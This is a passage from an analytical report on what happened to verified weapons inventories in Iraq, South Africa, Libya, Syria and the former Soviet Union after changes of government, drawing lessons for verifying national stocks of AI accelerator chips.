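| Biological equipment | 1,112 | 87 | 8% |
| Chemical equipment | 1,925 | 668 | 35% |
| Missile production equipment | 472 | 383 | 81% |
| Missile test equipment | 169 | 85 | 50% |
| Missile engines and components | 1,611 | 1,453 | 90% |

These figures add up to 2,676 of 5,289 items, or about half, although only 29 per cent of the photographed sites had been looted. Counting looted sites therefore understates the loss of equipment. The same would be true of chips if a country kept most of its accelerators in a few large data centres and lost those first.

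The estimate could be too low or too high. UNMOVIC acknowledged that it could not tell whether equipment inside undamaged buildings was still there, and it had no post-war images of 33 sites. Some of the equipment it counted as removed may instead have burned or been under rubble. The images also did not establish when the equipment was removed. In May 2004 UNMOVIC did not know whether it had still been at the sites when the fighting began. In April 2004 the IAEA could not say whether looters had taken it or somebody was clearing the sites to rebuild them.

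Undamaged buildings would be a much bigger problem for a chip verifier than they were in Iraq, where looters often took a factory apart to get at its machinery. Thieves can carry accelerators out through the door of a data centre without damaging the roof or cooling plant, so an intact building would not show that the chips were still inside.

### Two sites in detail

Iraq made and stored explosives and propellants at Al Qaqaa, a complex of about 30 square kilometres south of Baghdad. In December 2002 inspectors listed everything in its chemical stores and compared the list with the managers' records. By November 2003 every building in the stores lay in ruins. According to UNMOVIC's *Nineteenth quarterly report* (2004), the listed chemicals included 23 tons of magnesium powder, which burns at very high temperatures. UNMOVIC concluded that fire might have destroyed most of the chemicals, so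 their absence was weak evidence of theft. It did not know what had happened to some 800 pieces of declared chemical equipment elsewhere in the complex.

The best-known loss was of high explosives that the IAEA monitored because they can set off a nuclear weapon. The agency had inventoried the stock in January 2003 and checked part of it again in March. On 10 October 2004, about 18 months after the government fell, Iraq's interim government told the agency that more than 340 tonnes had disappeared after April 2003 (Arms Control Today, *Did Iraqi Materials, Experts Escape?*). The agency knew from its January count how much had been there, but it had no record of its own to confirm when the explosives disappeared.

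Muthanna had been Iraq's main chemical weapons plant. In the early 1990s inspectors sealed the remaining hazardous waste in bunkers and other structures there. UNMOVIC's satellite images showed no change around the bunkers up to May 2004. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team searching for weapons on the ground, then reported that somebody had broken into all the sealed structures. Either the break-in happened after May or the damage was not visible from above.

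The Survey Group could not tell whether Saddam's government had removed equipment from Muthanna after 1998 or looters had taken it after March 2003. UNMOVIC could narrow down the timing for the bunkers, because its inspectors had found the seals intact and Iraqi guards on duty in December 2002, but it could not say what was missing. One bunker held hundreds of old sarin rockets that nobody had counted. Inspectors in the early 1990s had thought it too dangerous to list them and had closed the bunker with tons of concrete instead.

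Iraq's remaining nuclear material was better accounted for than the tagged equipment. In August 2004 IAEA inspectors verified 550 tons of it at a storage site near the Tuwaitha nuclear complex. The United States had already removed 1.8 tons of low-enriched uranium and about 1,000 radioactive sources with the interim government's consent, and had informed the agency. Iraq's ordinary safeguards agreement allowed the August inspection while the Security Council's wider inspections remained suspended.

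The agency had no comparable access to the industrial equipment it had sealed. Its satellite images showed that whole buildings had disappeared, along with high-precision milling and turning machines and electron beam welders. By October 2004 it had found none of this equipment. A chip agreement might reduce the same risk by giving inspectors a second legal basis for access to the hardware, for example through each data centre's licence, in case the main treaty stopped working.

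### Engines in the scrapyards

Inspectors found the first tagged item by accident. In January 2004, IAEA staff visited a Rotterdam scrapyard that had received a shipment containing a small amount of refined uranium ore. Their photographs of the yard showed engines from SA-2 missiles. In April, UNMOVIC experts went there and examined one engine that workers had pulled from the scrap. Its serial number matched a missile in their database that UN inspectors had tagged and Iraq had never declared as fired.

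Staff at the yard remembered seeing five to twelve similar engines in January and February, and thought others might have passed through unnoticed. Since November 2003 they had also seen pieces of steel and alloy marked "Iraq" or "Baghdad" in shipments from the Middle East. The company and the Dutch government cooperated, but UNMOVIC could not establish how many monitored items had gone through the yard.

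In June the inspectors visited scrapyards in Jordan and found another 20 engines. They also found chemical reactors, heat exchangers and a mixing bowl for solid missile fuel, some still carrying UN tags. A large amount of other equipment had no tags and was in very good condition, according to Gulf News' *Missile engines found in scrapyard*. Demetrius Perricos, UNMOVIC's acting head, told the Security Council that the visits gave only a snapshot, because dealers quickly re-exported the metal.

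When UNMOVIC inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, 326 SA-2 engines were awaiting destruction. By the end of November 2004, inspectors had watched the authorities destroy 23 engines in Jordan and 22 in Rotterdam. If all 45 recovered engines came from the Iraqi stock, about 14 per cent of it had been recovered.

The size of the original stock is also in doubt. The Survey Group reported that Iraq had imported more than 680 SA-2 engines after 1998, but Iraq had declared only 380. Iraq could not make liquid-fuel engines, so reliable import records would have settled the total. Most countries similarly depend on imported accelerators. Inspectors could have made a small test of whether Iraq's declaration was complete by checking engines in a foreign scrapyard against UNMOVIC's database. An engine whose number was missing could have been evidence for the higher figure.

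Inspectors could use the old records to recognise an engine and prove where it came from, but not to stop a truck at the border, identify who had sold the engine or locate the others. UNMOVIC asked all of Iraq's neighbours whether monitored goods had crossed their territory. Jordan let inspectors into its scrapyards. Syria and Iran replied that no such scrap had passed through, and Saudi Arabia had not answered by May 2005. UNMOVIC had no inspectors in those three countries, so it could do little more than record their responses.

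An inspector could look up a stolen accelerator by its serial number in the same way, but would first have to notice it. A rocket engine stands out in a Dutch scrapyard, whereas a stolen accelerator in a foreign data centre would look like the legally acquired ones around it, and its new owner would have no reason to disclose its serial number.

### The list and the access in different hands

After the invasion, UNMOVIC had better records than the Survey Group but lacked its access to sites, former officials and captured Iraqi files. UNMOVIC's archive held about a million pages and a database of sites that its inspectors had updated after each visit. The two groups needed each other's information, but the Survey Group refused to share its results with UNMOVIC despite repeated public appeals, according to Arms Control Today's *UN: Iraqi Weapons Sites Looted* (2004). UNMOVIC added in May 2004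 that the Survey Group had not asked it for information either.

The Survey Group briefed UNMOVIC in October 2004, two days after its main report was published, but UNMOVIC received none of the supporting documents, interview records or details of site visits. UNMOVIC also noted that the report did not cover what had happened to the dual-use equipment under UN monitoring, the part of the inventory it most needed to update. In March 2005 a UNMOVIC official still described what the Americans had shared as "bits and pieces".

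Iraq had imported 819 Scud missiles, and UN inspectors had spent years trying to account for them. The Iraq Survey Group's *Resolving the Retained Scud-Variant Missile Question* describes Iraqi papers that listed the serial numbers of all 819 and that Iraq had reportedly never disclosed to the UN. Using these papers, the Survey Group reached the same result as the inspectors: two missiles remained unaccounted for. The inspectors' count, made while the government was deceiving them, had therefore come as close as the government's own records allowed. The papers came to light when the government fell, but they went to the occupying power rather than to UNMOVIC.

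The two sets of evidence could not be combined for long, because the Survey Group ended its site visits in November 2004, when Iraq had become too dangerous, and UNMOVIC closed in 2007 without having returned. UNMOVIC's archive contained Iraq's declarations, intelligence from member states and the names of Iraq's suppliers, so the Security Council then had to consider who could see it (Security Council Report, *Update Report No. 10*). A chip verifier would hold similar secrets and should decide in advance who will take custody of them if it closes.

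### Organised theft or a trade in scrap

In March 2005 Sami al-Araji, Iraq's deputy minister of industry, said that unknown people had run an organised operation to take dual-use equipment, mostly between mid-April and mid-May 2003. He called it "sophisticated looting" but had no evidence of where the equipment went, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Reports Cite Looting at Iraqi Sites; UNMOVIC Future Discussed*. The IAEA moved towards a similar view during 2004. In April it thought the removals might be looting or rehabilitation of the sites, but by October it described the dismantling as "widespread and apparently systematic". A Western diplomat told Arms Control Today that the dismantling had continued at least until the end of 2003.

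But much of the equipment was clearly scrapped. Arms Control Today's *More U.S. Claims on Iraq WMD Rebutted* reports that about 130,000 tons of scrap metal passed through Jordan alone between June 2003 and June 2004, and that UNMOVIC thought this was only a small part of Iraq's exports. The engines in Rotterdam were in a yard that recycled high-grade stainless steel, and anyone who had stolen them for a missile programme would be very unlikely to send them there.

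The kinds of equipment that disappeared also suggest a commercial motive. About 90 per cent of the missile components disappeared, but only 8 per cent of the biological equipment, although much of that equipment was portable and potentially useful for weapons. UNMOVIC suggested that this was because the biological sites were smaller and probably had better local guards. Another possible reason is that bench-top laboratory equipment contains little valuable metal.

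Orderly dismantling does not prove that a foreign weapons programme had ordered a building's contents, since a demolition crew salvaging steel would also work systematically. The scrapyard finds may overstate the importance of the scrap trade, because inspectors searched scrapyards, where they would not have found a lathe sold to a working factory. UNMOVIC's experts also heard in Jordan that a lot of high-quality industrial equipment had left Iraq. Most likely both trades operated at once, with alloys melted down as scrap and good machines sold for reuse.

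The machine tools are the closer precedent for chips. An accelerator is worth far more in working order than as scrap, so a thief would try to sell it to somebody who could run it. The IAEA had listed and sealed the Iraqi machine tools, and 18 months after the invasion it could not locate one of them.

### The old shells

The Bush administration had argued before the war that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes. The Survey Group found no weapons stockpiles and no revived programme, but US forces kept finding old chemical munitions. In May 2004 they found a roadside bomb made from a sarin shell. By September the Survey Group had counted 53 chemical munitions, all from before 1991. The New York Times reported in 2014 that US troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs between 2004 and 2011, also all from before 1991.

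UNSCOM had known since the 1990s that Iraq's figures were inconsistent. In July 1998 an inspector found an Iraqi document which indicated that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document back. If Iraq had overstated its use by that many, the calculated stock would have been too low by the same number. A manager who records working accelerators as scrapped would understate a chip inventory in the same way.

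Iraq also said that it had "lost" 550 shells filled with mustard agent soon after the 1991 war, and that the contents would have decayed. UNSCOM doubted this after it tested shells from a former storage site and found that the agent in them was still 94 to 97 per cent pure after seven years.

The shells found later proved that Iraq's declarations had been incomplete, but not that the government had deliberately kept every shell. Iraq's army had fought a long war with chemical weapons and then secretly destroyed many of them without full records, so it could easily have lost track of thousands. A verifier who found a few thousand undeclared accelerators after a coup would likewise be unsure whether the old government had hidden or lost them.

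New rulers may be unable to resolve discrepancies in the previous government's inventory. When the Survey Group asked former Iraqi officials about the 550 mustard shells, many apparently repeated the explanations they had given the UN. It also recorded a new account, in which the Special Republican Guard still had the shells in March 2003. The officials no longer had a government to protect, but they lacked reliable records, and UNMOVIC continued to list the shells as unaccounted for.

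## South Africa, Libya and Syria: what new governments disclosed

In South Africa, Libya and Syria, inspectors who had dealt with the old government went on to work with the new one, so the old and new governments' declarations can be compared. In Iraq, by contrast, the occupying power kept UN inspectors away from the sites after the invasion. South Africa's outgoing government opened its nuclear accounts before it gave up power. Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya declared most of its chemical weapons but hid some, and Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria misled inspectors for eleven years.

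### South Africa's enriched uranium

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, each containing about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and a pilot plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, raised that share to up to about 90 per cent. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered technicians to take the bombs apart. They melted down the uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. In September 1991 South Africa accepted full IAEA inspection. Its first declaration, at the end of October, listed the uranium but did not mention the bombs.

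The agency's member states had asked it to check that the declaration was complete. Inspectors could measure the uranium in the stores, but that would test only its correctness. To find out whether South Africa had kept any back, they had to work out how much the plant could have made. Enrichment moves uranium-235 from one stream of material to another without creating or destroying any, so the amounts must balance:

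uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

If the figures for feed, waste and losses are right, subtracting waste and losses from feed gives the amount of product. If the declared stock is well below that amount, even after allowing for uranium that a research reactor burned as fuel, somebody may have hidden the rest.

South Africa gave the inspectors operating records that went back to the 1970s. The inspectors needed these records because the enrichment plant had not run steadily. For example, a chemical reaction in the process gas shut it down in August 1979, and it produced no more highly enriched uranium for nearly two years. An estimate based on the plant's capacity alone would have overstated its output by enough uranium for more than one bomb.

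In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but the uranium-235 balance had an apparent discrepancy. Waste is a common source of error in these balances, because there is a lot of it and the operator has little reason to measure it carefully. If a plant has left 300 tonnes of waste, and samples put its uranium-235 content at 0.40 per cent, give or take 0.01, then the waste holds 1,200 kilograms of uranium-235, give or take 30. The IAEA assumes that 25 kilograms is enough for a bomb, so the measurement uncertainty could hide enough material for one.

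The inspectors reviewed the records, and in September 1993 the agency concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. But measurements made in the 1970s and 1980s were too imprecise to rule out a small hidden stock, and later auditing could not make them more precise.

In March 1993, de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. The agency added weapons specialists to its team, and they compared records of the uranium sent to the bomb makers with records of what came back. They concluded that all of it had returned. They had less evidence about the weapons themselves, because the government had destroyed the design documents before the announcement.

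Nelson Mandela's government took office in May 1994 and kept these arrangements. The same corporation held the uranium, under the same chief executive, Waldo Stumpf, and inspections continued. Even so, the IAEA did not conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. That conclusion also depended on wider rights of access, which South Africa had granted in 2002. Reaching it took 19 years, even though the country had good records, no war and two successive governments that wanted the matter settled.

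The main nuclear disclosures came before the election, so they can't show that a new government reveals more than an old one. Project Coast, South Africa's secret chemical and biological weapons programme, comes closer to a test. The outgoing government wound it up and said its stocks were gone. In January 1997 police arrested the programme's former head, Wouter Basson, on drug charges and found trunks of project documents he had kept. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, used the documents in public hearings the next year. Mandela's government was willing to have the programme exposed, but it obtained these papers through a drug arrest.

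Inspectors could audit a country that makes its own accelerators in the same way as the Valindaba plant, with better results, because chip makers count their output exactly. Most countries import their accelerators, so inspectors would have to rely on purchase records or, if those were missing, on electricity bills. If each accelerator, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a data centre that drew 14 megawatts could have been running 10,000 of them. A 10 per cent error in that estimate would amount to 1,000 accelerators, and the estimate leaves out any that were switched off or still in their boxes.

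### Libya's chemical weapons

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004, shortly after Gaddafi renounced chemical weapons. It declared 24.7 tonnes of mustard agent, about 1,390 tonnes of chemicals used to make such agents, 3,563 empty aerial bombs and three former production plants. Within weeks, the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), watched the Libyans crush the bombs.

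Libya took much longer to destroy its mustard agent. It began only in October 2010 and stopped in February 2011, when a heating unit failed. It had destroyed 13.5 tonnes, which left about 11 tonnes in a desert depot at Ruwagha. The uprising against Gaddafi also began that February, and the inspectors could not return until November, after his death. They found the remaining stock in place and no sign that anyone had taken any of it.

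The declaration was therefore still correct after the civil war, but it turned out to be incomplete. In late November 2011 the new authorities reported chemical weapons that Gaddafi had never declared. In January 2012 OPCW inspectors confirmed that these included several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent, with a few hundred kilograms more of the agent in plastic containers. Every munition on the 2004 list had been empty. Gaddafi had given up thousands of unfilled bombs but kept a much smaller number of ready-to-fire shells through seven years of inspections.

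Libya finished destroying its mustard agent in early 2014, just before the country split between rival governments, but about 500 tonnes of precursor chemicals remained at Ruwagha. In 2016, with armed groups active in the region, the UN Security Council endorsed a plan to remove them, as the recognised government in Tripoli had requested, and a Danish ship took them to be destroyed in Germany. Removing the stock ended the need to keep verifying it in a country where nobody could guarantee inspectors safe access. It would be hard to persuade a government that wanted to keep using its accelerators to accept the same remedy.

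### Ten drums near Sabha

Libya also had a large store of uranium ore concentrate, a powder that needs a lot of further processing before use in a reactor or a bomb. In 2013 the United Nations reported about 6,400 drums of it at a former military site near the southern town of Sabha, and IAEA inspectors visited that December. The Libyan National Army, which opposed the government in Tripoli, later took control of the area, so the government answerable for the declaration no longer held the drums.

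The agency planned an inspection for 2022 but postponed it because of the fighting. When inspectors arrived in March 2023, ten drums containing about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium were missing. The agency told its member states, and the news became public within a day. The Libyan National Army then announced that it had found the drums about five kilometres away, and suggested that an armed group from Chad had taken them, thinking they were weapons, and then abandoned them. A video that its spokesman sent to Reuters showed a worker counting 18 drums, eight more than the agency had reported missing.

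Inspectors went back later that month. The agency said afterwards that they had found most of the missing uranium, but that a relatively small amount was still unaccounted for. The whole 2.5 tonnes was a quarter of the natural uranium that the IAEA assumes could be enough for a bomb, so the remainder had little military importance. But nobody outside Libya could say when the drums had left the store or who had moved them.

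The loss of ten drums out of 6,400 was small enough for a sampling inspection to miss. An inspector would have to check about 1,660 drum positions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. A verifier that samples only enough to catch significant losses accepts that it will miss losses this small. That is reasonable for ten drums of uranium ore concentrate, and perhaps for ten accelerators.

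If the army's account is right, the thieves dumped the drums once they knew what was in them. Uranium ore concentrate has few buyers, whereas a thief who had taken ten servers would easily have found one.

### Syria's declaration under Assad

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States had threatened air strikes. Assad's government declared its stocks, and other countries then helped to remove 1,308 tonnes of chemicals, according to Kimball's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (2026). The original declaration listed 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader* (2025), and the OPCW now counts 26 declared locations.

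Syria's declared stock of chemical weapons was real, and inspectors verified its destruction. This led to claims on social media that Syria had no chemical weapons left, although the OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) recounts that by September 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times after discoveries by investigators, and that another 20 issues were unresolved. Syria plainly had undeclared weapons, because Assad's forces were still using chemical weapons, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The amendments alone would not have proved concealment, since an honest government with poor records could in principle make many of them too.

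One of the open issues shows how a government can blame a missing item on war damage. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had struck a declared former production site the month before and destroyed two gas cylinders from a chlorine attack at Douma in 2018. Inspectors had last seen those cylinders at a different site, and nobody had told them of a move. Israel often bombed Syria, so the account was possible, but the inspectors could no longer examine the cylinders to check it.

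In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still held and resolve every outstanding question. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights. The inspectorate raised 26 issues in total and closed seven.

### What access has produced since December 2024

Rebel forces overthrew Assad in December 2024. Two months later, according to UN Geneva's *Syria*, the OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, visited Damascus with a nine-point plan that began with a new inventory of sites, equipment, munitions, chemicals, documents and people. Inspectors would re-baseline, starting again from what was in the country and using the old declaration as one source among several.

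The OPCW had information about more than 100 locations in Syria beyond the 26 declared ones. Its teams had made three trips to Syria and visited nine sites by July 2025 (OPCW, 2025), and had visited more than 20 by late May 2026 (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026). If all the visited sites were among the 100 and the teams kept the same pace, visiting the rest would take nearly five more years, which is close to the working life of an accelerator.

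Some early results were modest. In August 2025 a team took samples from rotting, buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent in them. More samples in January 2026 contained a second agent. By spring the OPCW thought at least four of the locations it had visited should probably have been on Syria's declaration.

In January the new government handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents, and in March another three containing more than 7,500 pages. The inspectors scanned these three and returned the originals, so a copy would remain in The Hague if the government in Damascus changed again. Syria said it had supplied more than 60,000 pages by June (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*), all of which somebody has to translate and read. In October the foreign minister spoke of more than 100,000 documents (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000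 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*), but in November another minister said 100,000 pages, which fits the earlier count better.

The work stopped on 17 March 2026, when the inspectors left because of the regional war that followed the US and Israeli attack on Iran. They returned in early May and went to several undeclared locations in the north of the coastal region and in central Syria. The OPCW said they found dozens of undeclared munitions there, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said there were more than 70 bombs and rockets, as well as ingredients for sarin, according to *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*, a news agency report republished by Hit 96.7. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

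On 15 June Syria amended the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, some empty munitions and two storage facilities. The storage facilities should not count as old omissions, because they were where the government had put the new finds. In August inspectors verified that the stock matched the latest declarations, and Syria destroyed 42 aerial bombs in their presence. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that this was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of chemical munitions in Syria (quoted in Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*, 2026). If Katoub's count was right and included those 42, about 30 munitions remained to be destroyed. The US delegate at the same meeting mentioned rockets among the items due for destruction.

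The latest figures from the OPCW and UN officials, with one from the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, are as follows:

| What | Count | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Locations declared under Assad | 26 | May 2026 |
| Further locations under suspicion | more than 100 | May 2026 |
| Locations visited since March 2025 | more than 20 | May 2026 |
| Production facilities declared | 27 under Assad, 1 more since | June 2026 |
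| Questions about the original declaration | 26 raised, 19 still open | end of June 2026 |
| Aerial bombs destroyed under verification | 42 | August 2026 |

Surprisingly, there were still 19 open questions about Syria's declaration, the same number as in the last weeks of Assad's rule. Inspectors had not yet closed any of them, despite 18 months of access, tens of thousands of pages and a cache of hidden weapons. Finding a bomb proves that the declaration left something out, but to close a question such as how much sarin Syria produced, inspectors need to account for the whole amount, including whatever the army used or poured away.

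Discoveries have continued. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, said in a speech reported by the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat that in early November 2026 a team identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons. By then, lack of money was the larger threat to the work. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that the organisation was short a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, and that Dallafior intended to pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria, where the new government had opened the sites.

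### The restoration of Syria's rights

The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. The 2021 decision had required the head of the OPCW to confirm first that Syria had met all the demands of July 2020, including answering every outstanding question. The Syrian Network for Human Rights objected that this had not happened. But in November 2025 the member states had changed the procedure to let the Council restore the rights in view of "any progress made". In July the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances" and concrete steps towards cooperation, according to AFP's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria* (2026).

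The decision therefore rewarded cooperation and left open whether the declaration was complete. One argument for this approach is that a new government that had to account for every gram its predecessor made might never qualify, and would have less reason to keep searching. The risk is that the OPCW has given up one of its few inducements before visiting most of the suspected sites.

Russia, formerly Assad's main ally, disputed the OPCW's account of the delay. It saw the May finds as grounds for a "depoliticised" examination, and its delegate said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself", as quoted in UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In September Russia welcomed the restoration of Syria's rights but blamed the OPCW for dragging out the old questions for more than ten years. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the munitions, which the Syrian state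 has now declared and inspectors have seen.

### Why the lists became more complete

A government that has hidden weapons has to go on hiding them, because admitting to any of them would expose its earlier lies. Its successor can blame those lies on the old government. This is probably the main reason why Libya's new authorities reported the mustard shells within weeks of Gaddafi's death, and why Syria's new authorities opened sites that inspectors had been unable to enter for a decade. The same explanation fits the undisclosed SS-23 missiles that came to light in eastern Europe as communist rule ended.

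Both governments also had something to gain. Libya's had come to power with NATO's help. Syria's wanted its voting rights back, foreign money for the clean-up and better relations with the West. Kimball lists seven states that were working with it, including the United States, France and Turkey. Without these inducements, a new government might still have no interest in protecting its predecessor, but it would have less reason to spend money and risk its soldiers looking for old bombs.

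New rulers can also have secrets. The Associated Press (2026) notes that the OPCW found that the Islamic State group also used chemical weapons in Syria's war, so Assad's army was not the only force that had them. A government formed by former rebels might be slower to trace what rebel groups had captured or made. Similarly, a new government might disclose the old army's secret data centre while its own security service was secretly installing chips in another.

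### What happened to the items themselves

Correctness depends less on what the new government wants than on who was guarding the items during the fighting. The clearest loss in Syria happened more than a year after Assad had gone. The new government improved completeness by reporting 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo to the OPCW, and inspectors visited the area in late January 2026. But the government lost the cylinders before anybody could verify what they held. Syria's army opened an investigation, and by late May the OPCW was still waiting for its findings.

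After Assad fell, Israel's air force struck what the foreign minister, Gideon Saar, called "the residual chemical weapons capabilities", so that radicals could not get them. The strikes may well have kept some weapons out of dangerous hands, but they also destroyed an unknown quantity of items that inspectors could have counted. *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the United Nations' machine-made transcript of the September meeting, records Syria's UN ambassador complaining that repeated Israeli attacks had at times completely halted verification work. A foreign power that feared who might get a collapsing state's accelerators might likewise bomb its data centres, and the verifier would have to decide how many chips to count as destroyed.

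Fighting does not always ruin a count. Libya's declared mustard agent came through the 2011 war untouched, while looters in Iraq took apart whole factories. The mustard agent was poisonous, hard to move and stored in one remote depot. Libya's uranium drums had some of the same protection, and only ten of about 6,400 went missing. This evidence suggests that accelerators would be more likely to disappear, since they are harmless to carry and often housed near cities.

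Custody mattered, as well as the type of item. South Africa had a single custodian throughout and no fighting around its stores, and its uranium stayed in its declared location. At Sabha, in Libya, the government responsible for the declaration did not control the store, and an inspection due in 2022 was delayed until 2023. For chips, it would help to know before a crisis who physically guards each large site and whom those guards would obey if the capital fell.

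### Only the cooperative cases are visible

These countries are a biased sample of changes of government. Inspectors learned about the hidden shells in Libya and the bombs in Syria because the new rulers let them. A successor that found a secret stock and decided to keep it would confirm the inherited declaration, and outsiders could not tell it from a successor that had found nothing. The cases show that some new governments disclose hidden weapons and that an old declaration can turn out to be wrong even after years of inspection, but they can't be used to estimate how often new governments disclose what they find.

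The sites visited inside Syria are a biased sample too. Inspectors had visited about 20 locations by the spring of 2026, and at least four of them, or about one in five, seemed to be sites that should have been declared. That rate does not reliably imply 20 omissions among 100 suspected locations, because the inspectors went first to places that looked important and were safe to reach. In October 2026 Dallafior still described assessing the sites of greatest proliferation concern as the most urgent task, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. The unvisited sites could hold less than the early ones, because the best leads came first, or more, if the worst sites are in the most dangerous areas.

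### Lost records and reluctant witnesses

Even a willing government can reveal only what it can find out. Syria's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, listed land mines, damaged sites, and records that Assad's government had hidden or destroyed among the obstacles, according to Arab News. Flatoff reports that Katoub, the official responsible for getting the file closed, told an interviewer he did not believe Syria would ever manage a "100-percent accurate declaration".

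Former staff can fill some of the gaps, and the OPCW has interviewed Syrian chemical weapons experts several times. But Syria is also holding 18 suspects over the chemical attacks, including senior officers, and is preparing to try them. Victims have every right to expect this, though a chemist who reveals where the last barrels are may incriminate himself, and he might prefer to leave the country or claim not to remember. Records may also survive outside the government's possession, as they did in South Africa, where Basson kept his files in trunks.

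How much lost records matter depends on what inspectors are trying to prove. In May 2026 they could recognise an undeclared bomb without records once they had access to the building. To show that there were no more bombs, they would need production figures, which took years to reconstruct even in South Africa, where the plant's logs were intact. For accelerators, a foreign manufacturer's sales records could replace lost records, but only for chips that the manufacturer knew it was selling to the country under inspection.

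A more basic difference is that Libya and Syria were giving up weapons that the treaty banned and that their new rulers had little wish to keep, whereas a new government would want its predecessor's accelerators. The nearest parallel is South Africa's enriched uranium, of which the country still has roughly 220 kilograms. Because successive governments were allowed to keep the stock, they could be open about it, and they have let the IAEA inspect it while turning down American requests to give it up.

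A new government that discovered 5,000 hidden accelerators would be more likely to report them under an agreement that worked the same way. If the penalty for the old government's omission were confiscation, or a cut in the country's permitted total, the new ministers would have a reason to keep the chips hidden as soon as they learned of them. The agreement could instead give every new government a fixed period, perhaps a year, to correct the inherited declaration and bring the extra chips under inspection without losing them.

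## The end of the Soviet bloc: verified inventories divided among new states

New governments in South Africa, Libya and Syria each inherited a list that covered a single country. When the Soviet Union dissolved on 25 December 1991, fifteen states took its place, and several of them held parts of stocks that the Soviet government had declared to other countries. The Soviet government had recently signed two large arms treaties, one covering tens of thousands of tanks, guns and aircraft, and the other a much smaller number of long-range missiles and bombers. Neither treaty was yet in force. Most Soviet uranium and plutonium had never been on a list that outsiders could check.

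### A declaration in dispute from the first day

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed on 19 November 1990, limited the number of tanks, other armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could each keep 20,000 tanks. When they signed, the states exchanged lists of their holdings. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*, the Warsaw Pact declared 33,191 tanks, so its members had to get rid of 13,191.

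The number of units and sites on a state's list also determined how many inspections it had to accept. A government could therefore reduce both its inspections and the amount of equipment it had to destroy by declaring less. The Soviet list contained a third fewer inspectable units than Soviet negotiators had led NATO to expect, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Before signing, the Soviet army had moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. The move was legal, though some NATO states called it a circumvention. The army had also reassigned some of the remaining equipment to naval infantry, coastal defence and missile forces, which the Soviet government claimed were exempt.

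At a US Senate hearing in 1991, NATO's supreme commander, General John Galvin, said the Soviets reported moving 57,000 items, destroying 10,000 and converting 7,000. US intelligence could not locate about 18,000 of them. Senator Jesse Helms argued that these 18,000 were still west of the Urals and that the Soviets had deliberately left them off the list. By his count, the Soviets should have had to destroy 37,670 items instead of 19,670. Galvin thought much of the missing equipment was under a roof, where satellites could not see it. More satellite images would not have settled which of them was right.

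Ratification could go ahead despite this disagreement because in June 1991 the Soviet government had accepted limits on the reassigned equipment and promised to destroy at least 14,500 of the items east of the Urals. NATO inspectors had no access there, so the Soviets undertook to destroy the equipment where satellites could see it. The Soviet Union dissolved six months later, but Russia took over the promise. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that Russia and Kazakhstan destroyed the last of the excess tanks in 2003. The promise was easy to take over because most of the equipment was surplus and other countries could observe its destruction without sending inspectors.

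### One allowance for eight states

Eight of the new states had equipment that the treaty covered. In January 1992 Russia's representative told the others that only Russia needed to ratify the treaty, and that it would then arrange any adjustments with its neighbours. The others refused, and the NATO states supported them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Senior officers from the new states spent the next three months working out how to divide the Soviet allowance. The Russian military did much of the detailed work. It also had experienced inspectors, who went to Germany for a practice inspection a month after the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

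The eight states signed the resulting agreement in Tashkent on 15 May 1992. Russia could keep 6,400 tanks west of the Urals, Ukraine 4,080 and Belarus 1,800. Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia could have 220 each, Moldova 210 and Kazakhstan none. The quotas add up to 13,150, the Soviet ceiling. The three Baltic states stayed out because joining might have made the Soviet troops on their soil look legitimate, so Russia was responsible for the equipment there until it was withdrawn.

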